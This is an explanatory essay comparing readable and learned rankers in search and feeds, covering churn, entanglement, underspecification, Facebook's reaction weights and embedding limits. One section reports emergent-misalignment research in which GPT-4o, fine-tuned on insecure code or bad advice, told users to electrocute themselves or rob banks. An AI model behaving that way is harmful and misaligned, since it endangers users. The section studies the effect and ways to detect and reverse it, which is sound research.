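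Christopher Potts of Stanford argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despair, because people designed and built the networks. If Potts is right, engineers could keep the most accurate network and learn to understand it, rather than give up ranking quality for a readable model.

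### When the ranker has to read text

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels and sound files. Text is an intermediate case because a single word means something, unlike a single pixel, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words fit together. An additive ranker can use text only after something else has turned it into signals. If none of those signals reflects the "for someone" in a question about collecting a prescription, the ranker's curves can't recover that information.

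SPLADE, a method for the first stage of search, is designed to represent meaning in a form that people can read. It uses a language model such as BERT to give each query and document a weight for every word in a fixed vocabulary, and most of the weights are zero. A page about automobiles might get 2.1 for "automobile", 1.8 for "car" and 0.9 for "engine", even if "car" never appears on it. The query "cheap car" might get 1.2 for "cheap" and 1.5 for "car". The score is the sum of the products of the weights for each shared word, so this page scores 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. BM25 would give the page zero if neither query word appeared on it.

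*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training penalizes weights above zero, which keeps the lists short enough for an ordinary inverted index. According to *The Pre-Training Study of Expanded-SPLADE Models on Web Document Titles* (2026), a search engine can also combine these weights with its other signals in the same index during the first round of matching.

An engineer who asks why the page matched "cheap car" can find the weight of 1.8 for "car" and lower it if it is wrong, but it is much harder to explain why BERT assigned that weight. SPLADE also depends heavily on the words that BERT adds. *SPRINT* (2023) reports a test in which researchers removed the words that the second version of SPLADE had added to documents. On six of eight test collections, SPLADE then did worse than a simpler model that never adds words. Much of SPLADE's quality therefore comes from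 added words and weights that engineers can see and edit but can't fully explain.

*Approximate Cluster-Based Sparse Document Retrieval with Segmented Maximum Term Weights* (2024) reports scores for a SPLADE model that its researchers trained on one collection of web passages and tested on 13 other collections. The average nDCG@10 was 50.1, but scores ranged from 15.1 on a collection of scientific papers to 80.6 on questions from Quora. Given this range, the ranking quality lost by choosing a readable model could also vary a lot between kinds of text.

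SPLADE has a built-in disadvantage against cross-encoders and large language models because it computes the query's weights and the document's weights independently of each other. These SPLADE scores are also from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to the size of today's gap.

Google's engineers adopted DeepRank even though they could not fully explain it, which suggests that the gap was already large before those improvements. For text, then, readable models probably give up much more ranking quality than the 5% to 10% they lose on Web30K, though no single figure is very reliable.

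### When the input is a person's history

Feeds rank items mainly by users' past behavior. Kuaishou's OneRec did well in live tests, but it replaced the company's whole pipeline, so its gains don't show how much hand-built signals contributed to ranking quality. Two other companies tested the signals' contribution more directly.

Engineers at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, had built many cross features, which describe a person and an item together, such as how often a person has clicked on a restaurant when the app showed it. Some newer rankers drop such features and read only the sequence of a person's past actions. In *MTGR*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a transformer at Meituan that reads the sequence but keeps the cross features, then removed them to measure the effect.

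The measure of ranking quality was how often the model ranked an item a person clicked above one the same person did not click. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Ranker | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Best older model | 67.9% |
| Small transformer with cross features | 68.3% |
| Small transformer without cross features | 66.9% |
| Large transformer with cross features | 68.7% |

Removing the cross features lowered the small transformer's score by 1.4 points. The large transformer used ten times as much computation as the small one and scored only 0.4 points higher. Han and colleagues concluded that a bigger model can't make up for the missing features, although they reported removing them only from the small model. The large transformer, with its cross features, raised orders by about 1% in a live test, and Meituan now uses it for most of its traffic.

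A test at VK, a Russian social media company, had a different result. In *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking*, Trapeznikov, Gulevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied the company's short-video ranker. Many of the ranker's hand-built inputs were ratios, such as clicks divided by the number of times people saw a video. One part of its network was good at multiplying inputs but had no direct way to divide them. The researchers added a step that uses 1/x as well as x, so a single layer could compute a/b as easily as a × b.

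They then compared both networks with and without the ratios. The table shows how often each version put two videos from the same session in the right order by viewing time.

| Network | With hand-built ratios | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies only | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| Multiplies and divides | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Without the ratios, the old network predicted viewing time barely better than guessing, but the new one lost only half a point. For likes and shares, the new network did slightly better without them. VK then ran a two-week live test of the new network without ratios against the old network with them. The new network increased likes by 3.25% and viewing time by 0.33%. The new ranker had 40% fewer inputs, and its model took 42% less time to run.

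The two results may differ because VK's network could still recover what was removed, while Meituan's may not have been able to. VK removed the ratios but kept the counts behind them, so the network still had all the information and only needed a way to divide. Meituan removed its cross features, and its transformer read at most 1,000 older actions and 100 recent ones, which may not have been enough to work out how often someone had clicked on a restaurant over a longer period. A hand-built signal seems to be worth much more when it contains information the network can't get elsewhere than when it only saves the network a calculation.

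Both companies compared neural networks with other neural networks. Neither tried an additive model or one with a limited number of pairs, so it is still unknown how much ranking quality a fully readable feed would lose. VK's engineers did remove one readable input from their ranker, the ratio of a video's clicks to its views. They can still calculate it when they investigate a bad result, but they can no longer correct the ranking by correcting the ratio.

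## Whether a change affects only what it was meant to change

In the toy scorer, the cap on log(anchors) changed only the scores of pages with more than 31 links. Changes to learned systems are rarely this narrow, partly because training sets all the weights together. Once VK had removed the click ratio from its ranker, its engineers could correct a bad ranking only by retraining the network or adding a rule on top of it. Retraining may also reorder videos that were already ranked well.

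### Entanglement

When a training procedure fits many weights at once, the best weight for one signal depends on all the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add, remove or clean up one signal, or change the training data or settings, the weights on the other signals may change when they retrain.

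Suppose a page's correct score is 2x, where x measures its relevance, and the ranker receives x from two separate feeds, a and b. It computes

score = w₁a + w₂b

While both feeds work, any two weights that add up to 2 give perfect scores. Training procedures often choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Here that pair is 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2, compared with 4 for weights of 2 and 0.

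If feed b then fails and reads zero, every score falls from 2x to x, even though feed a still contains all the information the ranker needs. The order of the pages stays the same, but a rule that hides pages scoring below 10 will hide too many. If b fails for only some pages, the order can change too. A page with x = 10 should score 20 and rank above a page with x = 6, which scores 12. If b fails for the first page alone, that page scores 10 and ranks below the second.

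Repairing the feed can cause another error. Suppose the ranker keeps learning from new examples while b is down. The weight on b has no effect on the score when b is zero, so training leaves that weight at 1 and raises the weight on a to 2, which makes the scores correct again. When engineers fix b, every score jumps to 3x. Sculley and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a model has adapted to a badly scaled signal and another team corrects the signal without telling anyone.

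They recommend regularly testing the model without each signal in turn, to find signals that engineers can drop. In this example, a retrained ranker does just as well without b, so engineers could drop b and avoid the problem. But it also does just as well without a, so an engineer who looked at the two results separately might conclude that both feeds were useless and drop them.

Even without a neural network, a regression on two readable signals would behave the same way. A formula with hand-set weights is safer because engineers can change one weight and leave the rest alone. Someone who knew the feeds were copies could also write 2a and keep b as a backup.

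### How one training step spreads

Neural networks have a further problem, which is that unrelated queries share weights. Suppose a tiny network scores one page for "cheap flights" and another for "piano lessons". Input p is 1 for the flights page and 0 for the piano page, and input q is the reverse. The network computes

score = v × (u₁p + u₂q)

All three weights start at 1, so both pages score 1. A rater then marks the flights page as spam, so its score should be 0. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.1, v and u₁ fall to 0.9, while u₂ stays at 1 because it had no effect on the flights page's score.

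The flights page now scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the kind of change the engineers wanted. But the piano page also changes, to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although nobody gave the network any new information about pianos. If another page about piano lessons scores 0.95 through other parts of the network, that page moves into first place.

More generally, a small step on one example changes the score of another by about

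change ≈ −(step size) × (error) × Σ (g × h)

For each weight, g is how strongly it affects the first score and h is how strongly it affects the second. Here only v affects both, so the second score changes by −0.1 × 1 × 1 = −0.1, as above. The second score stays the same only if the two examples use separate weights or the effects cancel out. In a network with millions of weights, neither is likely to be exactly true.

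Engineers can't simply remove this sharing, because it also makes a network useful. For example, it lets RankBrain apply what it learned about "used cars" to "second-hand cars". Engineers can add the piano query to the training examples to keep its score from changing, but they can't do this for every query people might type.

### Prediction churn

Engineers can measure how far a change has spread by comparing the old model's outputs with the new one's. Prediction churn is the share that differ:

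C(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)]

Here A and B are the two models, x₁ to xₙ are the examples, and the bracketed term is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. For a ranker, each example could be a query, and disagreement could mean putting different pages first.

*Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, showed that churn can vary widely for the same gain in accuracy. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 91%. At best, B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes one more in every hundred, so churn is 1%. At worst, B fixes all of A's errors, which are 10% of the examples, and makes new ones on another 9%, so churn is 19%.

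High churn also makes an improvement harder to confirm. In the best case, every difference is a win for B, and people need to check only about 10 differences to be confident that B is better. In the worst case, they have to check almost 1,000.

A network can have high churn even when it is retrained with nothing changed. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, so two runs can produce different models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes five runs of the same image classifier. All were about 76% accurate, but their predictions for individual images varied dramatically. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) contrasts neural networks with linear models trained on a convex measure of error. Such a measure has no separate local minima where different runs could end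 up, so retraining a linear model on the same data normally gives almost the same predictions.

Companies have found the same problem in live rankers. According to *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (2024), training one company's ranking model twice on the same data produced noticeable differences in side-by-side comparisons. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) explains that these differences can grow in advertising and recommendation, because two versions show people different items, collect different clicks and then train on different data.

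### Training a model to stay close to the old one

Cormier and colleagues reduced churn by changing the new model's training labels. If the old model was right about an example, they averaged its prediction with the true label. For example, a true label of 1 and an old prediction of 0.6 gave a training label of 0.8. If the old model was wrong, they halved the true label, so the new model was trained toward a smaller correction.

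They tested this on three data sets with three kinds of model. Churn fell in all nine cases, by 14% to 46%, and the new models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points. In one case, a 30% cut in churn raised the chance that checking 100 differences would confirm an improvement from about 42% to 87%. None of the models were neural networks.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, tested a simpler method on networks. Distillation means training one model partly to imitate another. They mixed the old model's prediction into every label, even where the old model was wrong:

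new label = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × old prediction

A smaller λ keeps the new model closer to the old one. In the tests below, the old model was trained on 1,000 examples and the new one on those plus 1,000 more. For each method, the table gives the lowest churn among the versions that were at least as accurate as a model retrained from scratch.

| Task | Retrained from scratch | 2016 method | Distillation |
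|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.1% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 18.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Census records (Adult) | 6.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |

Distillation worked best on all four tasks, but more than a quarter of the predictions on CIFAR10 still changed. These networks were trained on very few examples, so churn in a large ranker may be much lower. Even so, a repair to one query would count as narrow only if churn were extremely low.

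Imitation also tends to preserve the old model's mistakes, including the one engineers are trying to fix. They can exclude the bad result from the imitation, but they would also have to exclude the results of similar queries with the same fault, and they may not know which queries those are.

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keep both versions of a model running and combine their outputs. Methods for classifiers don't directly apply to recommenders, which produce ordered lists, so *FINEST* (2024) fine-tunes recommenders to preserve those lists. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tries to identify the unstable predictions by training one extra model and checking where the two disagree. On all eight held-out data sets, this disagreement predicted later changes better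 than a single model's own uncertainty did.

### Equal scores on the test set

The two-feed example also shows why a retrained model can change in ways that ordinary tests miss. All three of these rankers are perfect while both feeds work:

| Weights on a and b | Score with both feeds | Score if b reads zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2x | 2x |
| 1 and 1 | 2x | x |
| 0 and 2 | 2x | 0 |

No test that uses working feeds can tell the models apart. Researchers call this underspecification: the training data and the usual measure of quality do not determine which of several models training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of image classifiers, language systems and medical risk models, changing only the random starting weights. The versions did almost equally well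 on the standard test set.

D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests on the versions, measuring properties such as accuracy on unusual inputs and fairness to different groups of people. The versions' results sometimes varied ten times as much on these tests as on the standard one. A company that retrains a ranker to fix one fault may therefore lose another good property by chance. It can train several versions and keep the one that does best on the stress tests, but this helps only with the properties those tests measure.

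When companies update newer models, the models still get some questions wrong that they used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems. In each of the five updates, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved.

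Sheng and Lu looked for a measure that could detect these failures without the correct answer. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Adding a measure of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. They also showed that a system could send the riskiest questions back to the old model, though no single measure of risk worked best everywhere.

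### Side effects of fine-tuning a language model

A narrow change to a language model can have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

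*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain that misbehavior.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misbehavior, while good advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. In mixed training sets, bad health advice caused mild misbehavior when it made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code did so only at 75%.

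Wang and colleagues attribute this to something similar to the shared weight in the piano example. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o already had an internal feature that was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening that feature helps the model produce bad car advice, but also affects the model's answers about money and health. The researchers found that artificially strengthening the feature made the original model misbehave, and that weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them misbehave less.

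The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the training subject. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen, which has an unusual design.

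The same experiment shows how a test can miss a side effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misbehavior rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but their discriminatory behavior rose by 0.18 on the larger set.

Researchers disagree about how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed it from GPT-4o, and that a similar number of good health answers reduced the rate to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally fast recovery in a smaller model trained on financial advice. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar.

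Other 2026 work suggests developers may be able to predict or prevent some of the spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well-behaved its answers to particular questions would be afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a few internal directions during training cut broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero.

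These researchers studied chat answers, not search results, and mostly trained models on deliberately bad examples. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on good answers to the same prompts, the average increase in bad behavior was close to zero. This research shows that narrow training can change behavior surprisingly far outside its target, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary ranking repair would do so.

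### Hand-built changes spread too

A change to a hand-built system can also affect results that engineers meant to leave alone, especially when a rule depends on several items at once. X multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625. Suppose one author has posts scoring 0.20 and 0.19, and a rival has a post scoring 0.18. The author's second post drops to 0.119, so the rival's post ranks between the author's two. Engineers then fix a fault that had lowered the second post's score, and its score before the penalty rises to 0.21. It now ranks first, so the penalty applies to the author's other post instead. That post drops from first place to third, with a score of 0.125, even though nobody changed anything about it.

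Old hand-written code can cause much worse surprises. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) provides a rare count of the questions affected by a small change to a hand-built formula. Irankhah and Arif recorded the questions for which BM25 put a relevant passage in the top ten. They then changed its constants slightly, one at a time, or replaced BM25 with one of three neural methods, and counted how many of those questions no longer had a relevant passage there.

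| Change | Natural Questions (1,600 successes) | HotpotQA (6,484) | FiQA (306) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ from 1.5 to 1.2 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| b from 0.75 to 0.65 | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| Replace with BGE | 97 | 143 | 28 |
| Replace with E5 | 63 | 156 | 38 |
| Replace with SPLADE | 89 | 125 | 28 |

Even a small adjustment to BM25 lost some good results. An engineer can see from the formula that lowering k₁ from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the maximum a repeated word can add to a passage's score from 2.5 times the word's weight to 2.2 times. Passages that repeat the query's words many times will therefore tend to rank lower. But the engineer has to run the new version to find out which 20 questions lose good results.

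The neural methods lost more of the earlier successes, but replacing a whole method is a much bigger change than adjusting a constant, so this isn't a fair test of which kind of system is easier to change narrowly. The replacements also gained far more successes than they lost. On Natural Questions, for example, E5 lost 63 and gained 1,422.

Engineers can reduce the losses by keeping BM25 in the system. Irankhah and Arif gave each passage 1 / (60 + rank) points from each method's list and sorted by the total. For E5 on Natural Questions, this cut the losses from 63 questions to 12, but it also cut the net gain from 1,359 to 997. On HotpotQA, combining BM25 with either E5 or BGE reduced the losses and increased the net gain.

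### Measuring a change before release

Engineers often can't tell from a network's weights which results a change will affect, but they can run both versions before release and compare them. Cormier and colleagues note that measuring churn doesn't require correct answers, so a company can use a huge number of past queries and ask people to grade only the results that differ. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* similarly recommends measuring the difference between models' predictions before deploying them.

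Testing on a large sample of searches makes the lack of a readable formula much less serious for common queries. If a new ranker damages one search in a thousand, a sample of a million will contain about 1,000 examples. Rare effects are harder to rule out. If people find no harmful changes in a random sample of a million, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. A search engine that handles a billion queries a day could still return 3,000 newly bad results daily.

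Past queries also can't fully represent new ones. When engineers can read a change, such as the cap on log(anchors), they can tell which pages will keep their scores for any query without testing a sample.

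## Which failures engineers can foresee

An engineer who caps the credit for links can work out which pages will keep their scores, but not how website owners will respond. In 2008, Google's search team trusted its hand-made formula partly because it feared that a learned model would fail badly on unfamiliar queries. Both kinds of ranker have since failed seriously. Engineers predicted some of these failures from the design, researchers found others by testing, and users ran into others first.

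### Content farms

Around that time, Google's results were filling up with pages from content farms, websites that publish huge numbers of cheap articles to earn advertising money. According to notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Hyung-Jin Kim said the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Pandu Nayak explained that the anchor signal judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Google had to develop new signals to promote better pages, so it set up Kim's page quality team.

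The toy scorer shows how such a business could work. Suppose an expert's page on an obscure subject has one link, ten occurrences of the query words and ten clicks. It scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A content farm publishes a page with the same number of matching words but only one click, and links to it from ten of its other articles. That page scores 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and ranks first. The ten articles cost five dollars, and each can also rank for its own subject.

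Anyone who read this formula could see that links were valuable and that one owner could create them cheaply. But the formula doesn't include the price of an article or the advertising income from a visit, which determine whether anyone will do so. Kim and Nayak both described Google as responding to a problem that had already appeared, so the company seems to have learned of the failure from its live results.

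Publishing a formula makes this kind of manipulation easier, because website owners can calculate what to change. Keeping the formula secret gives only partial protection, because a content farm can publish a thousand articles, see which ones rank well, and write more like them. The same method could work on a neural ranker that nobody can read.

Kim said that people still complain about page quality and that AI has made the problem worse. AI's effect was easier to predict than the original content farms, because engineers who know that a ranker can make 50-cent articles profitable can expect more of them when a language model writes articles for less.

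### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's feed is a better-documented case of people setting a readable number and then discovering its effects. In 2016, the company added five reactions to its "like" button, including "love" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the feed's ranking formula counted each reaction as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that someone who chose a reaction had probably responded more strongly to the post than someone who clicked "like".

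One employee warned that favoring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The employee had foreseen from the weights what kind of harm could follow, but neither employee knew how large it would be.

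Angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, so the totals could have made the risk look small. A 2020 document put angry reactions at 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have been worth about 2.1 billion points, or 3% as much as the likes. But if one post got 100 likes and another got 30 angry reactions, the second would score higher with a weight of 5 (150 points to 100) and lower with a weight of 1 (30 to 100).

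Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and to one and a half times in 2020. In September 2020, it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. In 2019, staff had proposed weighting the reactions differently, but the company held back. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out." Some staff also argued that anger could be essential to protest movements. The delay came partly from a disagreement about values, which a more readable formula would not have settled.

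After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site was unaffected. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation between anger and bad posts. However, Facebook was also adjusting other signals, so the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the newspaper of misinforming readers about the weights, and emphasized that engineers had to choose some value for the new reactions. Facebook had given all five the same weight, so it had not singled out anger for promotion.

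People also found ways to exploit Facebook's formula, even though the company kept the weights secret. A comment containing only "yes" or a period counted as much as 15 likes, and some users posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook stopped counting single-character comments. It had also allowed a weight of up to 600 for live video. An internal document blamed that weight for helping several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the U.S. Capitol in January 2021.

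Another fault was arithmetic. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, which worked for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But the formula had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion, so even half that score was enough to put a post at the top. Merrill and Oremus report that a data scientist discovered the missing limit in 2019. An engineer could have foreseen this failure completely, without knowing anything about users, by asking how large a score could get.

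Facebook's ranker combined weights set by people with software that predicted each person's reactions from more than 10,000 signals. The unlimited scores and the heavy weight on anger were faults in the hand-built part, which staff could read. That helped them suspect the problem and made the weights easy to change, but it did not make the company look for the problem or act on the warning.

### Neural rankers on unfamiliar text

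Researchers can test the fear about unfamiliar queries by training a ranker on one kind of text and testing it on others. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 collections for this purpose in *BEIR*, including scientific papers, tweets, financial questions and arguments. They tested rankers mostly trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web questions and passages. The table gives the nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and the average difference from BM25 on the other collections.

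| Ranker | MS MARCO | Other collections, compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.8 | |
| ANCE (bi-encoder) | 38.8 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B (bi-encoder) | 40.8 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT (one embedding per word) | 40.1 | +2.5% |
| BM25 followed by a cross-encoder | 41.3 | +11% |

The bi-encoders easily beat BM25 on text like their training data but did slightly worse than BM25 on average on other collections. Some of the shortfalls were large. On a collection of arguments about controversial questions, TAS-B scored 16.2 and BM25 scored 36.7. The cross-encoder did much better, beating BM25 on 16 of the 18 collections, though it also scored below BM25 on the collection of arguments.

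The tests also revealed a fault unrelated to the subject of the text. When TAS-B searched papers about COVID-19, the median length of its top results was ten words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues traced the difference to the measure of error that each model's developers used in training. They found the preference for short documents by looking at the results, though someone who studied that measure might have predicted it.

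BM25's advantage came partly from gaps in the labels. People can't grade every document, so they usually grade those that existing search systems find, and researchers count the rest as irrelevant. On the COVID-19 papers, 32% of TAS-B's top ten results were ungraded, compared with 6% of BM25's. When the team graded 980 ungraded query-document pairs, ANCE's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and overtook BM25's, which rose only from 65.6 to 66.8.

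Newer models do far better on BEIR. BM25 averaged about 42 across the 18 collections in 2021. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) lists averages of 55 to 63 for six more recent embedding models, though the sets of collections may differ slightly. Several researchers have argued that developers now fit their models to BEIR, so these scores are weaker evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar text.

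Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They used BRIGHT, a test in which the right documents often share few words with the question, and fine-tuned two bi-encoders on some of the questions in each subject before testing them on the rest. The larger one found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions but only 25% for new questions on the same subjects, so results on known questions did not predict how the models would handle new ones. Most subjects had fewer than 100 training questions, and a company with millions of past searches might do much better.

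### A limit on what one embedding can do

Tests revealed the BEIR failures, but researchers have also tried to predict failures from the design of a bi-encoder. A bi-encoder scores a document by multiplying each number in the document's embedding by the matching number in the query's and adding the products. Suppose each embedding contained only one number, and three documents had the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive query would rank 3 and 2 highest, and a negative query would rank 1 and 2 highest. No query could rank the first and third documents above the second, even if a person wanted those two.

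More dimensions allow more combinations. If every possible set of k documents out of n should be retrievable, Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets, and every embedding has length 1. Each relevant document must score at least 2γ more than every irrelevant one.

The proof depends on how many queries fit into the space. If document i is only in one set and document j is only in another, the first set's query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second set's query must score j above i by 2γ. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart. Each possible set needs its own region around its query, and a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of these regions.

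A collection of 100 documents has 4,950 possible pairs. With a required gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions for these pairs. For sets of ten from a billion documents, the minimum is 81, and for sets of 1,000 it is 6,177, more than the roughly 4,000 dimensions in the largest embeddings researchers commonly use. The true requirement may be higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, they needed more than 18 dimensions for all pairs from 100 documents.

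They then built a simple test called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers. Across all the queries, these answers come from the same 46 people and cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 people. The table shows the share of correct answers that each ranker found.

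| Ranker | In the top 100 of 50,000 | In the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per word) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever (bi-encoder) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding (bi-encoder) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (bi-encoder) | 4.8% | 19.0% |

Embedding models that did well on BEIR failed at a simple retrieval task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read the 46 descriptions together. BM25 also did very well, because each query names the exact thing to look for. But when synonyms replaced those terms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's performance on the smaller version of the task fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3. Anyone who knows that BM25 ignores meaning could have predicted its drop.

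Too few dimensions is probably not the main reason embedding models fail on LIMIT, even though the failure looks like one that researchers foresaw from the mathematics of embeddings. The smaller version of LIMIT fits into 12 dimensions when researchers choose the embeddings directly, and the models that failed had up to 4,096. Wikum and colleagues kept two models' document embeddings and calculated a good query embedding for each question. On nearly all of their 20 data sets, including LIMIT, this found at least 95% of the relevant documents, so suitable query embeddings existed but the models did not produce them. After training on 700 LIMIT queries, a Qwen3 model found only 7% of the answers to new ones, while a model with one embedding per word found 99.8%.

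Other work also weakens the argument from dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that dimensions roughly proportional to k × log(n) are enough for nearly the largest possible gap between relevant and irrelevant documents. Growing a collection from a million documents to a trillion would therefore only about double the number of dimensions needed. The paper also shows that the largest possible gap in a large collection is about 1/√k. For sets of k = 1,000 documents this is 0.03, so no number of dimensions could provide the gap of 0.2 on which the figure of 6,177 is based.

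Single-embedding models are still limited on some kinds of query. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed ranking tasks in which single embeddings must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a model with several embeddings per document can stay much smaller. Leading single-embedding models did poorly on a test based on these tasks, and fine-tuning barely helped.

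These proofs show that some failures must exist and that allowing several embeddings per document can avoid them, but they don't identify which searches will fail. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine in advance which types of combination an embedding model will get wrong. Average quality is easier to predict. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) presents formulas that accurately predict it from the number of embedding dimensions and the size of the model.

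### When a query depends on "not"

*NevIR* (2023) tested whether rankers handle negation. It uses pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation, such as descriptions of a locked box and an unlocked box. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a ranker gets credit only if it ranks the correct document first for both. Random guessing would get credit for 25% of pairs. A ranker that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, so it gets one wrong and receives no credit.

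Most kinds of neural ranker did worse than guessing. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. These are the best scores they found for each type:

| Type of ranker | Both queries right |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25 | 2.0% |
| SPLADE | 9.9% |
| One embedding per word | 19.8% |
| Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
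| Language model comparing the documents | 77.3% |

People get essentially all of the pairs right. The readable formula did worst, which an engineer could have predicted because it only counts words. The neural failures were harder to foresee, because a transformer can represent the effect of "not". Researchers had to run the test to learn that many models had not learned to use it. The best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now old, so current language models may do much better.

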